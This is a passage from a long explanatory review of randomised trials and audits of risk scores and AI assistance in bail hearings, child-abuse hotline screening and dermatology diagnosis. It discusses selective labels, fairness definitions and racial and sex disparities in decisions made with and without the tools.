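| Non-white men | 28.7% | 29.9% | +1.2 (−5.4 to 7.8) |
| White men | 24.1% | 26.6% | +2.4 (−3.7 to 8.6) |

The score had almost no effect on how often the judge required cash bail overall, because it moved decisions in both directions. When the recommendation was cash bail, the judge required it in 52% of cases with the printout and 43% without. When the recommendation was a signature bond, the judge required cash in 11% of cases with the printout and 15% without. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) estimates that seeing the score made the judge agree with its recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often, with a standard error of 2.0.

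The final report, Griffin, Danser and colleagues' *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024), also found that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the judge saw the score and 58% when the judge did not. But 28% of people whose judge saw the score were arrested again before their case ended, compared with 27% of the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. No other outcome changed significantly either.

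Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail rarely changes behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave after a signature bond but not after cash bail. At that rate, requiring cash from an extra 13 of every 100 high scorers would prevent less than one new arrest, far too small an effect for the trial to detect.

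The researchers conclude that the score did no harm. That is probably too generous, because people with high scores had to post cash bail more often, with no measurable gain in public safety.

### Selective labels

Counting new arrests doesn't show whether the judge made better decisions. A good decision-maker would require cash bail only from people who would otherwise offend, but nobody knows how those who had to pay would have behaved without bail (the selective labels problem).

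| | No new arrest if given a signature bond | New arrest if given a signature bond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score hidden:** signature bond | 494 | 211 | 705 |
| **Score hidden:** cash bail | ? | ? | 238 |
| **Score shown:** signature bond | 503 | 202 | 705 |
| **Score shown:** cash bail | ? | ? | 243 |

The judge decides which outcomes the researchers see. In the score-hidden group, the judge's visible mistakes are the 211 people who had a new arrest after a signature bond. The judge's other mistakes are among the 238 people who had to pay cash bail, some of whom would have had no new arrest without it. Of these 238, 53 had a new arrest, since cash bail does not always keep a person in jail. The other 185 may have had no new arrest because they were in custody, or because they were never going to offend.

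All the unnecessary bail is in the cells with question marks. If a judge requires cash from harmless people in one group more often than from harmless people in another, the court's records won't directly show that bias.

### The judge with and without the score

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomising the score reveals how much it changes the judge's errors, even though the total number of errors stays unknown. Chance divided the cases, so the share of people who would have no new arrest after a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from sampling error. Each of these people either receives a signature bond, which is a correct release, or has to pay, which is unnecessary bail. Therefore:

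correct releases (shown) + unnecessary bail (shown) = correct releases (hidden) + unnecessary bail (hidden)

Rearranging gives:

change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct releases)

The right side uses only people with signature bonds, whose outcomes are known. (The published paper omits the minus sign at this step, but its final formula is correct.)

In the counts above, correct releases rose from 52.4% of all cases to 53.1% when the judge saw the score, so unnecessary bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points. Releases followed by a new arrest fell by about 1.1 points, from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, the two types of error fell by 1.7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points fewer errors to more than 5 points more, so these raw counts don't show whether the score helped or hurt.

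Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for people's characteristics and records. They too found no significant change in total errors or in either type of error, overall or for any race or sex group. This comparison is valid even if the judge knew things the researchers did not, a major advantage over studies that match people on their records.

### The score alone

No one in the trial received a decision from the score alone, so its errors are harder to estimate. Where the score and the judge agreed, their errors were the same, so only the cases where they disagreed can be compared. In the group whose scores were hidden from the judge, the judge released 195 people for whom the score recommended cash bail, and required cash bail from 89 for whom it recommended release.

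The researchers know what the 195 did after release. Suppose 130 of them had no new arrest. Following the score alone would have meant unnecessary bail for all 130. Nobody knows how the 89 would have behaved without bail, so the judge may have required it unnecessarily from anywhere from none to all of them. Following the score alone would therefore have led to between 41 and 130 more unnecessary bails than the judge's decisions did. Narrowing that range would require further assumptions.

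Data from the other half of the trial, in which the judge saw the score, narrow the range. Fewer people recommended for release had to pay bail in this half, so the researchers could observe how more of them behaved after release.

Using bounds of this kind, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that relying on the score alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did, both overall and among men and non-white people. For non-white people, it would also have led to significantly more errors in total. The results for women and white people were unclear. These findings suggest that human discretion spared many non-white people from having to pay bail. They don't prove that replacing the judge would have widened the racial gap, because similar effects can produce a clear result in one group and an unclear one in another.

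Whether the judge or the score does better also depends on how bad each type of error is. For new arrests, the judge is clearly better only if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. If the two errors are weighted equally, these data don't show whether the judge or the score is better, so the paper's conclusion that the score alone performs worse needs this qualification.

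The 2024 preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives a much lower figure for violent crime, 0.35. But only about 5% of people had a new arrest for violence, so nearly all cash bail is unnecessary by that measure, and requiring less of it will look more accurate. A rule that released everybody would probably look more accurate than both the judge and the score.

The same method can test any rule that researchers can apply to the old cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model, and prompted it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge in every race and sex group. They tested one prompt and an early model, which was not given the police account of the arrest or the lawyers' arguments.

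### Principal fairness

The comparisons so far count bail as correct whenever a person would have offended after a signature bond, even if they would also have offended after paying. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose a definition of fairness that takes account of what each decision would change. It sorts people by how they would behave under both decisions:

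| Type | After a signature bond | After cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Risky | New arrest | New arrest |

Decisions are fair if people of the same type have the same chance of cash bail, whatever their race or sex. Suppose a judge requires cash from 30% of men and 15% of women. The difference could be fair if more of the men are preventable cases, but not if safe men have to pay more often than safe women.

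A person's type can't be observed, because each person receives only one decision. Imai and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of each type by comparing people with similar records who received different decisions. For example, in the raw interim data, about 29% of people with signature bonds and 23% of those with cash bail had a new arrest. If the two groups had been alike, about 71% of people would be safe, 23% risky and the remaining 6% preventable.

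This requires stronger assumptions than the comparison of errors. One is that bail never causes offending, although a person who borrows money to pay it might steal to repay the debt. The other is that the judge knew nothing relevant beyond the recorded facts, but the judge also had the police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes knew whether the person had a job or family nearby. Imai and colleagues checked how far this kind of unrecorded information would alter their estimates. Most held up, but those for women became very uncertain.

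The study found that men were already more likely than women of the same type to have to pay, and that showing the judge the score seemed to widen the gap. When types were defined by violent crime, the increase was statistically significant except among safe people. The judge appeared to become more lenient with women of every type, which suggests that the score did not help the judge distinguish dangerous women from harmless ones.

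Without sorting by type, the gap between men and women grew from about 5.5 to 12 percentage points. The confidence interval for that increase runs from about −2 to 15 points, so the significant result depends on the statistical model. It also depends on small numbers, since only 74 women in the interim data had to pay cash bail and only 109 people of either sex had a new arrest for violence.

Imai and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, but a later paper, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), states without qualification that showing the score leads to more lenient decisions for women. The summary of the final report gives no results by sex.

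Imai and colleagues analysed racial fairness only among men, because there were too few women, and found no significant effect. In the raw data, the gap between non-white and white men was 4.5 points without the score and 1.2 points smaller with it, but the confidence interval for the change runs from a decrease of 10 points to an increase of 8, which would nearly triple the gap. The final report, with the full sample, also found no significant change in racial fairness, which makes a large effect less likely.

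### Judges who learn from earlier cases

All these calculations assume that a printout in one case doesn't influence the judge's decision in another. But a judge who sees the score in half of all cases may learn which facts count toward it and use that knowledge in the other half. Decisions in the two groups would then become more alike, and the trial would understate the score's influence.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, describe a different problem. People like to decide cases consistently, so a judge may pay little attention to a score that is available in only half of them. Suppose a judge starts to follow a score only after seeing it in more than 60% of cases. A trial that shows it in 50% would find no effect, but the same judge would follow it every time if the court provided it in every case. Judges may also respond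 less if the score labels too many people high risk, or if they notice its mistakes.

This is a practical concern in Dane County. The trial tested only a policy of showing the score half the time, but on 3 January 2020 staff began printing it for all eligible defendants in custody, according to Clark-Bernhardt (2019) in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

Imai and colleagues looked for influence between cases by testing whether the judge's decisions depended on how many printouts had appeared on the previous hearing date. They found no sign of it (p = 0.71). But the test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. It also can't detect learning that builds up over months. A better design would show the score to some judges always, to others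 half the time and to others never. This design needs many judges, but Raji and Liu report that only one took part in the trial Imai and colleagues analysed, although the final report refers to "Commissioners" in the plural.

The analyses also assume that the score affects behaviour only through the bail decision. The commissioner in the PBS story mentioned the PSA aloud in front of the defendant, who could in principle have reacted to it. More seriously, the score may have changed the supervision people received after release, which the analyses leave out.

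### The Utah trial

Results from one court may not hold in another. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a similar trial of the PSA, covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers.

When the Dane County judge disagreed with the score, the judge was usually more lenient. Utah's judges were far harsher than the score. When they did not see it, they required cash bail despite a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases, and did the opposite in only 5.0%. Seeing the score also had a larger overall effect in Utah. The share of people released without cash bail was about 18% when judges did not see the score and 24% when they did, a difference much too large to be due to chance. The same tool can therefore leave total releases unchanged in one court and increase them in another,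 depending partly on how strict the judges already are.

The Utah researchers also obtained everything the judges saw, including the police accounts of each arrest. Estimates of principal fairness depend on comparing people with similar files who received different decisions, and these records make that comparison more plausible.

They use the trial to argue that courts need more than a prediction of what a person will do if released. Their proposed "triage score" would also account for what the person would do after bail, including the possibility that bail makes offending more likely. A court would have to decide how much weight to give each outcome, including the harm of detaining someone who would have offended either way or not at all. If the Dane County estimate is right, bail would prevent misbehaviour by only about one arrested person in 20.

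## Child-abuse hotline screening in Allegheny County

Child protection agencies use risk scores at an earlier stage than courts do. When someone reports a concern about a child, hotline staff decide whether to send an investigator to the home. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for this decision since August 2016. Black people make up 13.5% of the county's population, but about half of the reports involve a Black child.

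An investigation may protect a child or bring a family help, but it can also frighten parents who have done nothing wrong, and it sometimes ends with the child in foster care. A group with a high selection rate is therefore not necessarily worse off.

### What call screeners see

State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, so the score matters only for other reports, most of which allege neglect. A caseworker gathers information, recommends for or against an investigation and runs the tool. A supervisor then makes the final decision.

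The original tool combined two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Each model gave every child in the household a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score. Since late 2018, the tool has predicted only foster care. It does not use race, but it draws on earlier child protection reports and on court, jail and other county records.

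In the first version, a foster care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which a supervisor could cancel by documenting a reason. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the later rules. If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child aged 16 or under, staff see a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number, and only a supervisor can approve a decision not to investigate. A low score in a household without young children produces a recommendation not to investigate, which staff can reject without approval. The investigators who visit families do not see the score.

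### The racial gap with and without the workers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the workers' decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with what the tool alone would have done. They simulated a rule that investigates every child with a score of 15 or more, which the tool labels "high risk", and no others. The rule would have selected 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points for the workers' decisions.

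County staff then told the researchers that their data included cases that should have been left out. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The last two rows of the table come from simple calculations on their counts.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
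|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, score of 10 or more | 89.7% | 75.8% | 13.9 |
| Tool alone, "mandatory" cases only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Cheng and colleagues chose a cut-off of 15 partly because it gave about as many investigations as the workers ordered. That no longer holds in the corrected data, where the rule selects 59% of children and the workers selected 47%. But the tool's gap is larger than the workers' at all three cut-offs, so the main finding does not depend on this choice.

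The workers did not narrow the gap by being more lenient towards Black families with a given recommendation. In the original data, they investigated about 69% of the Black children whom the simulated rule would have selected and 65% of the white children. Among those whom the rule would have left alone, they investigated 45% of Black children and 40% of white children. (The paper gives one of the underlying figures as 29.5%, but its own totals imply 19.5%.)

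The gap shrank because workers followed the tool loosely. A high score raised a child's chance of an investigation by only about 25 points, so the 20-point gap in high scores added about 5 points to the gap in investigations. The other 4 points arose because workers investigated Black children more often than white children with the same recommendation. Some of those 4 points may reflect differences in scores within each broad category, but Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that the county investigated Black families more often than white families with similar scores.

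### The workers' reasons

In July 2021, the researchers watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. Many thought the tool relied too heavily on a family's past contact with public services. One caseworker pointed out that parents with private insurance see private therapists, whose records never reach the county. Black families tend to have more contact with public systems, so workers who discount those records will weaken the link between race and investigation, even if they don't consider race.

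Workers also weighed the current allegation, which they thought the tool neglected. One family scored 20, but the child was already in custody, and the caseworker saw no use in an investigation. Another case scored only 11, but the caseworker recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, an earlier truancy report and dental problems. One or two of these alone would not have been enough.

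Five caseworkers said they considered whether racial bias had influenced the person making the report. Others said they ignored race, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place about three years after the decisions, when the county was using a different version of the tool. The researchers also showed the workers figures on the racial gap before asking about fairness, which may have prompted the workers to find reasons for it.

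Transcripts of real discussions are better evidence of how staff use scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found that caseworkers focused on very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they blamed the algorithm's emphasis on old data and its lack of context, and they rarely changed their decisions to match the score. These findings resemble what the Allegheny workers said, but they also show that staff can explain away a score they should have taken seriously.

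### A software fault as a natural experiment

A worker who agrees with a tool may be showing automation bias or may have reached the same conclusion independently. A family with a long history of reports tends to get a high score, and a worker who reads that history might investigate even without the score. To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases in which the displayed score is wrong but the rest of the worker's information is right. Creating such cases deliberately would be unethical because children's safety is at stake.

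During the first year and a half that Allegheny County used its screening tool, some database queries returned zeros instead of the true values, so the screen sometimes displayed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that the tool should have displayed with the workers' decisions in 11,802 reports. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right.

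Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the displayed one, and only about 30% of the others. If workers had simply followed the screen, families with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whatever their correct score. The investigators' findings support the workers' choices. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the underscored families they visited in this range, compared with 15% of the others.

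Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they investigated families with overstated scores about as often as families with correct ones. They investigated 66% of all families with a "mandatory" label and 57% of those labeled by mistake. Automation bias or reluctance to ask a supervisor for approval may explain some of that 57%, but nobody knows how many of these families the workers would have investigated without the label.

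Among families who should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated roughly the same share regardless of the score displayed. Yet the county investigated 71% of such families after it introduced the tool, up from 58% before. If a mistakenly low score made no difference, the displayed score cannot fully explain the increase. Workers may also have learned from the tool to take long histories more seriously.

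Families with extensive records were more exposed to the fault, because a false zero changes a score only if the true value is not zero. The recalculated scores could also include information that arrived after the call, such as a new suspect. If investigations produced some of that information, the workers would look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these later changes mattered less than the false zeros.

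The workers could look up the original records, which the fault had not altered, and they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Users of other tools may lack these advantages. Staff who have always worked with a score may be less able to notice when it is wrong.

### The Colorado trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool, covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday to discuss new reports and decide which families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of foster care. Families who were reported again stayed in their original group. The tool did not use the current allegation, and no score triggered an investigation by default.

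The main outcomes came from statewide hospital records. This avoids much of the selective labels problem, because hospitals record a child's injury whether or not anyone has investigated the family. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (29% in Grimon and Mills's January 2025 draft). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, which was barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.046).

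The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not investigate more families, or more of those with high scores. Their notes suggest that having the score spared them from searching through a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed since the last report.

Without the score, teams investigated Black children much more often than other children, even after adjustment for risk. Teams that saw the score investigated significantly fewer of the Black children with low scores, and Grimon and Mills detected no increase in harm. But only about 4% of the sample was Black, or roughly 170 children, so they could easily have missed an increase. Racial, ethnic and income gaps in harm fell by about half, but the changes were not statistically significant.

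No family in the trial received a decision based on the score alone, which would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated limits on how well such decisions could have worked. They concluded that workers who saw the score probably made better decisions than the score alone would have produced, and that automating the decisions would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children.

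A newer trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), also found benefits. It covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score during investigations. Children at the highest predicted risk received more services and entered foster care more often, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

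### Smaller gaps and better decisions

A smaller gap in investigations does not show that children are safer. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives child safety as the tool's only goal. If Black children in the county face more danger on average, for example because more of them live in poverty, equal investigation rates could leave some of them unprotected.

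Cheng and colleagues also tried to measure the quality of decisions. They counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or somebody reported the family again within two months. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%, and the researchers withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate.

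The measure is weak in any case. A child can enter foster care only if the authorities intervene, so an investigation can help cause the placement that appears to justify it. A second report may come from a feuding former partner and have nothing to do with the first.

Rittenhouse and colleagues have a stronger reply to the objection. They compared 79,725 reports from before and after the tool's introduction and found that the racial gap in investigations fell by 3.3 points, from 10.9. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by about half. Mistakes also became less common for both groups. The next table shows each type of mistake as a share of all reports.

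| | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation, and a child entered foster care within six months | 3.0% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Investigation that confirmed no allegation | 24.8% | 20.2% | 21.7% | 17.8% |

The racial gap in investigations narrowed most among high-risk families, where it fell by 6 points. The default rule probably explains much of this. Before the tool, staff investigated Black families more often than white families with equally high scores, and the rule made them treat the two groups more alike. The gap shrank partly because staff investigated more high-risk white families, so a smaller gap did not necessarily mean that fewer Black families were investigated.

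These results deserve some caution. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract with the county, as they disclose. The mistakes in the table also still depend on what county staff found and decided. The researchers used abuse reports, which the score does not affect, as a control group to allow for other reforms. The estimated effect on removals was similar but significant only at the 10% level. The overall gap in investigations also grew again in later years, although the improvement among high-risk families lasted.

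The size of the improvement also depends on the choice of data. In Stapleton and colleagues' figures, which start in 2015 and count children instead of reports, the gap fell by only 0.7 points.

### A simulated policy

Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the comparison with the tool alone as "purely theoretical" because the county never intended the tool to replace its staff. They are right that this comparison cannot show the effect of introducing the tool. The workers' gap was already under 8 points before the county introduced it, so it would be misleading to say that the workers saved families from an impending 18-point gap.

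The simulation is still useful as a component audit. It measures the disparity in the tool's recommendations and shows what might happen if the county automated the decision to save money, as some critics fear. It is also compatible with the later findings, because the tool's recommendations can be more unequal than the workers' decisions even though its default rule makes those decisions more consistent between Black and white families with the same score.

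### Overrides and workload

Workers may also have overridden the tool because they had too many cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the county investigates as many families as its resources allow, which would explain why the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45% after the county adopted the tool. If so, the county could not follow a rule that selects 59% of children for investigation, whatever its staff thought of the scores.

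But limited capacity alone would not have produced the smaller gap. If staff had randomly removed children from the tool's high-risk list until they reached the number they actually investigated, the rates would have fallen to about 54% for Black children and 39% for white children, a gap of 14 points, twice the real one. Random cuts would also not explain why workers caught so many scores that were too low.

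Workload could still affect which families staff choose and how carefully they check. The county could test this by comparing overrides on busy and quiet days. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure made people rely more on automated advice. If that happens at the hotline, staff would follow the tool more closely when they are busier, and the racial gap in their decisions could widen towards the gap in the tool's recommendations.

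## Doctors diagnosing skin disease with AI assistance

In Allegheny County, hotline workers' decisions had a smaller racial gap than their tool's recommendations. In an online experiment on skin disease, primary care doctors' diagnoses had a larger gap between light and dark skin than their AI model's. The model was about equally accurate on both, but its suggestions helped the doctors more with light skin.

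In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors, along with some trainees and other physicians. The doctors diagnosed diseases from single photographs, as they might when a patient sends in a picture. The 364 photographs covered 46 diseases, but 78% showed one of just eight diseases. About a third of the photographs showed dark skin, meaning the two darkest types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale.

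### How the experiment worked

For each photograph, a doctor typed up to three possible diagnoses, with the most likely one first. If the model's diagnosis differed, the website displayed it with three buttons that let the doctor make it the first choice, add it to the list or ignore it. The website then showed the correct answer.

The researchers used two models. The first, a neural network they had trained on about 31,000 images, classified 47% of the experiment's photographs correctly. On the eight main diseases, it was right for 58% of dark-skin images and 56% of light-skin images. They made the second model by replacing a random 65% of the first one's errors with correct answers. The second model's overall accuracy was 84%, and on the main diseases it was right for 82% of dark-skin images and 84% of light-skin images. Groh told MIT News that it represented what might be available in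 about five years. Both models would pass a component audit that compared accuracy by skin tone.

### Accuracy before and after the suggestion

Without help, dermatologists listed the correct disease for 38% of photographs and primary care doctors for 19%. The rate was lower on dark skin, by three percentage points for dermatologists and four for primary care doctors, though the dermatologists' difference could be chance. The next table shows how the weaker model's suggestions changed accuracy on the eight main diseases.

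| | First choice correct, alone | First choice correct, with the model | Correct disease on the list, alone | Correct disease on the list, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 27% | 36% | 37% | 60% |
| Primary care doctors | 13% | 22% | 17% | 47% |

The suggestion gave doctors a fourth entry on their list, but this hardly inflated the results. When the researchers counted the suggestion in place of the third diagnosis, the figures in the last column fell by only one point for each group.

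Among primary care doctors, the weaker model widened the accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five percentage points on both measures (p = 0.008 for first choices and 0.048 for the list). The gap in first choices grew from about three points to roughly eight. Accuracy still improved for dark skin, by about 6 points compared with 11 for light skin, when the average gain of nine points is split according to the mix of photographs.

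The researchers found no significant widening among dermatologists. An auditor who tested the model only with specialists could therefore have missed the problem.

### How equal advice can help unequally

A correct suggestion improves a diagnosis only if the doctor was wrong and accepts it. Ignoring the few cases in which a doctor swaps a right answer for a wrong one:

gain in accuracy = (share of images where the doctor is wrong and the model is right) × (share of those suggestions the doctor accepts)

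The figures in this example are invented. The model correctly diagnoses half of the images that doctors misdiagnose, whatever the patient's skin tone, but doctors accept its correct suggestions less often for dark skin.

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Doctor correct without help | 160 | 120 |
| Correct suggestions on the other images | 420 | 440 |
| Correct suggestions accepted | 126 (30%) | 88 (20%) |
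| Doctor correct with help | 286 | 208 |

The gap grows from 4 points to 7.8, even though doctors receive slightly more useful suggestions for dark skin. If doctors accepted 30% of these suggestions for both groups, the gap would shrink to 3.4 points, because they make more mistakes on dark skin that the model can correct.

Doctors can accept an AI's suggestions unequally across skin tones without any ill will. The rash of Lyme disease often looks like a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin, but it may be brown, purple or black on darker skin. A doctor who has mostly seen it on light skin may reject a correct suggestion because the rash doesn't look as expected. In the experiment, 67% of primary care doctors said they had not received enough training in diagnosing patients with darker skin, compared with 33% of dermatologists.

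Groh and colleagues suggest that the model prompted generalists to consider diseases they could not rule out, and that generalists knew less about what to rule out on dark skin. This could explain the result for first choices, because an unsure doctor might promote a wrong suggestion. It fits the list results less well. Adding a wrong disease to a list does not remove the right one, so wrong suggestions cannot have widened the gap between light and dark skin there. Either doctors turned down more correct suggestions for dark skin, or more of the model's correct answers for dark skin were diseases they had already listed. The experiment's data are public, so other researchers could check by comparing acceptance rates.

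### Random assignment and the order of the buttons

The experiment compared each doctor's answers before and after the AI's suggestion, instead of using a separate group of doctors without AI. Because the same doctor judged the same image twice, differences in skill between doctors did not affect the comparison. In many before-and-after studies, people might improve just from a second look, but these doctors could change their answer only by using the suggestion.

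The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to one of the two models, which let them measure the effect of the model's accuracy. The stronger model raised the accuracy of first choices by a further eight points. It also made doctors more willing to accept advice. On the 236 images where the two models gave identical answers, primary care doctors changed their list in 61% of cases with the stronger model and 54% with the weaker one. Nobody had told them how accurate their model was, but they could learn whether to trust it because they saw the correct answer after every image, which is quicker feedback than a clinic usually provides.

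They also randomised the order of the three buttons. When the button that made the AI's suggestion the doctor's first choice was at the bottom instead of the top, doctors clicked it 9 points less often. Their first choices were also less accurate, by 12 points for dermatologists and 7 for primary care doctors. Moving a button changed accuracy about as much as adding the weaker model did. The researchers did not find that the order affected the gap between skin tones.

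Skin tone was not randomly assigned. The light-skin and dark-skin photographs showed different patients, and the dark-skin photographs may have been harder to diagnose, which could explain part of the original gap. Three dermatologists helped select and check the images, which reduces this problem but can't eliminate it. The change in the gap is stronger evidence than its original size because it comes from the same doctors judging the same images with and without advice.

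A controlled experiment like this has a reference diagnosis for every image, so it avoids the selective labels problem that complicates audits of real decisions, such as those on bail. Researchers can also give doctors wrong advice without endangering anybody. When the model was wrong, doctors replaced a correct first choice with its suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. When the model and all of a doctor's own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists made the model's suggestion their first choice 10% of the time and primary care doctors 14%.

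### What the photographs leave out

Doctors in a clinic can examine the rest of the skin, ask about symptoms and look up the patient's history. With this information, a primary care doctor might rely less on the model, or might more easily recognise when it is right. The experiment also lacked the time pressure of a clinic. Wrong answers had no consequences for patients, and the doctors earned only $5 or $10 for taking part.

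The mix of diseases was artificial too. Cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer that affects fewer than one person in 10,000, appeared in 48 of the 364 photographs, or 13%. The researchers chose the eight main diseases partly because dermatologists expected gaps between skin tones in them. The average gap in a real clinic could therefore be quite different.

The doctors were also unusual. Most had responded to a recruitment email sent to 7,900 dermatologists and 10,000 primary care doctors, of whom only about 3% and 4%, respectively, took part. People who volunteer for a diagnosis quiz may be more confident about skin disease than their colleagues, or more curious about AI.

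Primary care doctors said they would refer 28% of cases to a dermatologist, and they were 4.4 percentage points more likely to do so for dark skin. Some of the patients they misdiagnosed might therefore get the right diagnosis after a longer wait. But dermatologists said they would order a biopsy for the lymphoma less often on dark skin, which could delay treatment. To find out whether AI assistance widens gaps in health, researchers would need to follow patients after diagnosis, ideally in a randomised trial inside a working institution, like the one in Dane County.

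### Later studies that compare patient groups

A follow-up experiment co-authored by Groh suggests the opposite. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 153 primary care doctors on 12 cases each, half of which showed dark skin. They arranged the images so that about 79% of the model's suggestions would be correct. Without assistance, doctors' first-choice diagnoses were right in 11.5% of cases, and assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. It also reduced the accuracy gap between light and dark skin from 4.6 points to 2.9.

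The true gap may not have shrunk, since the 95% confidence interval for the gap after assistance runs from about −2 to 8 points. The decrease is also uncertain in the paper's second experiment, in which 623 members of the public tried to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Their gap fell from 3.3 points to 1.7.

Xu and colleagues report that the 84% model in the 2024 experiment also narrowed the gap among primary care doctors, while the 47% model widened it. They conclude that the effect of assistance on equity depends on the model's accuracy. This is plausible, because doctors who see that a model is nearly always right may accept its advice even when a disease looks unfamiliar to them. But three models are too few to show how accurate a model must be to narrow the gap.

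In the follow-up, wrong AI advice lowered the public's accuracy by 21.1 points when it came with a written explanation from a language model, compared with 14.6 points when it was only a prediction. Wrong advice barely affected the doctors. The researchers attribute this to expertise, but the doctors' accuracy also had little room to fall, since they were right in so few cases to begin with.

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) came closer to a classic audit study in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. They randomly assigned 50 American doctors to watch a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman using the same script. The doctors answered four questions before and after getting help from GPT-4.

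| Patient in the video | Correct before GPT-4 | Correct after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

The gains were almost identical, and Goh and colleagues conclude that the assistance did not introduce or worsen bias. Their design rules out differences in the patient's symptoms, which the skin experiments could not do. But with only 25 doctors in each group, the trial could easily have missed a change of five points, or a fifth of one question. It also can't separate the effects of race and sex, and it covers only one case and a 2023 version of GPT-4. By May 2024, the chatbot sometimes gave a different recommendation for the same patient, so repeating the trial with the same product could produce a different result.

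### Chatbots in the public's hands

The gap between a model's performance alone and its performance with users can be much larger than in the skin experiments. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name relevant conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally would, which was usually a search engine or a health website.

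Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

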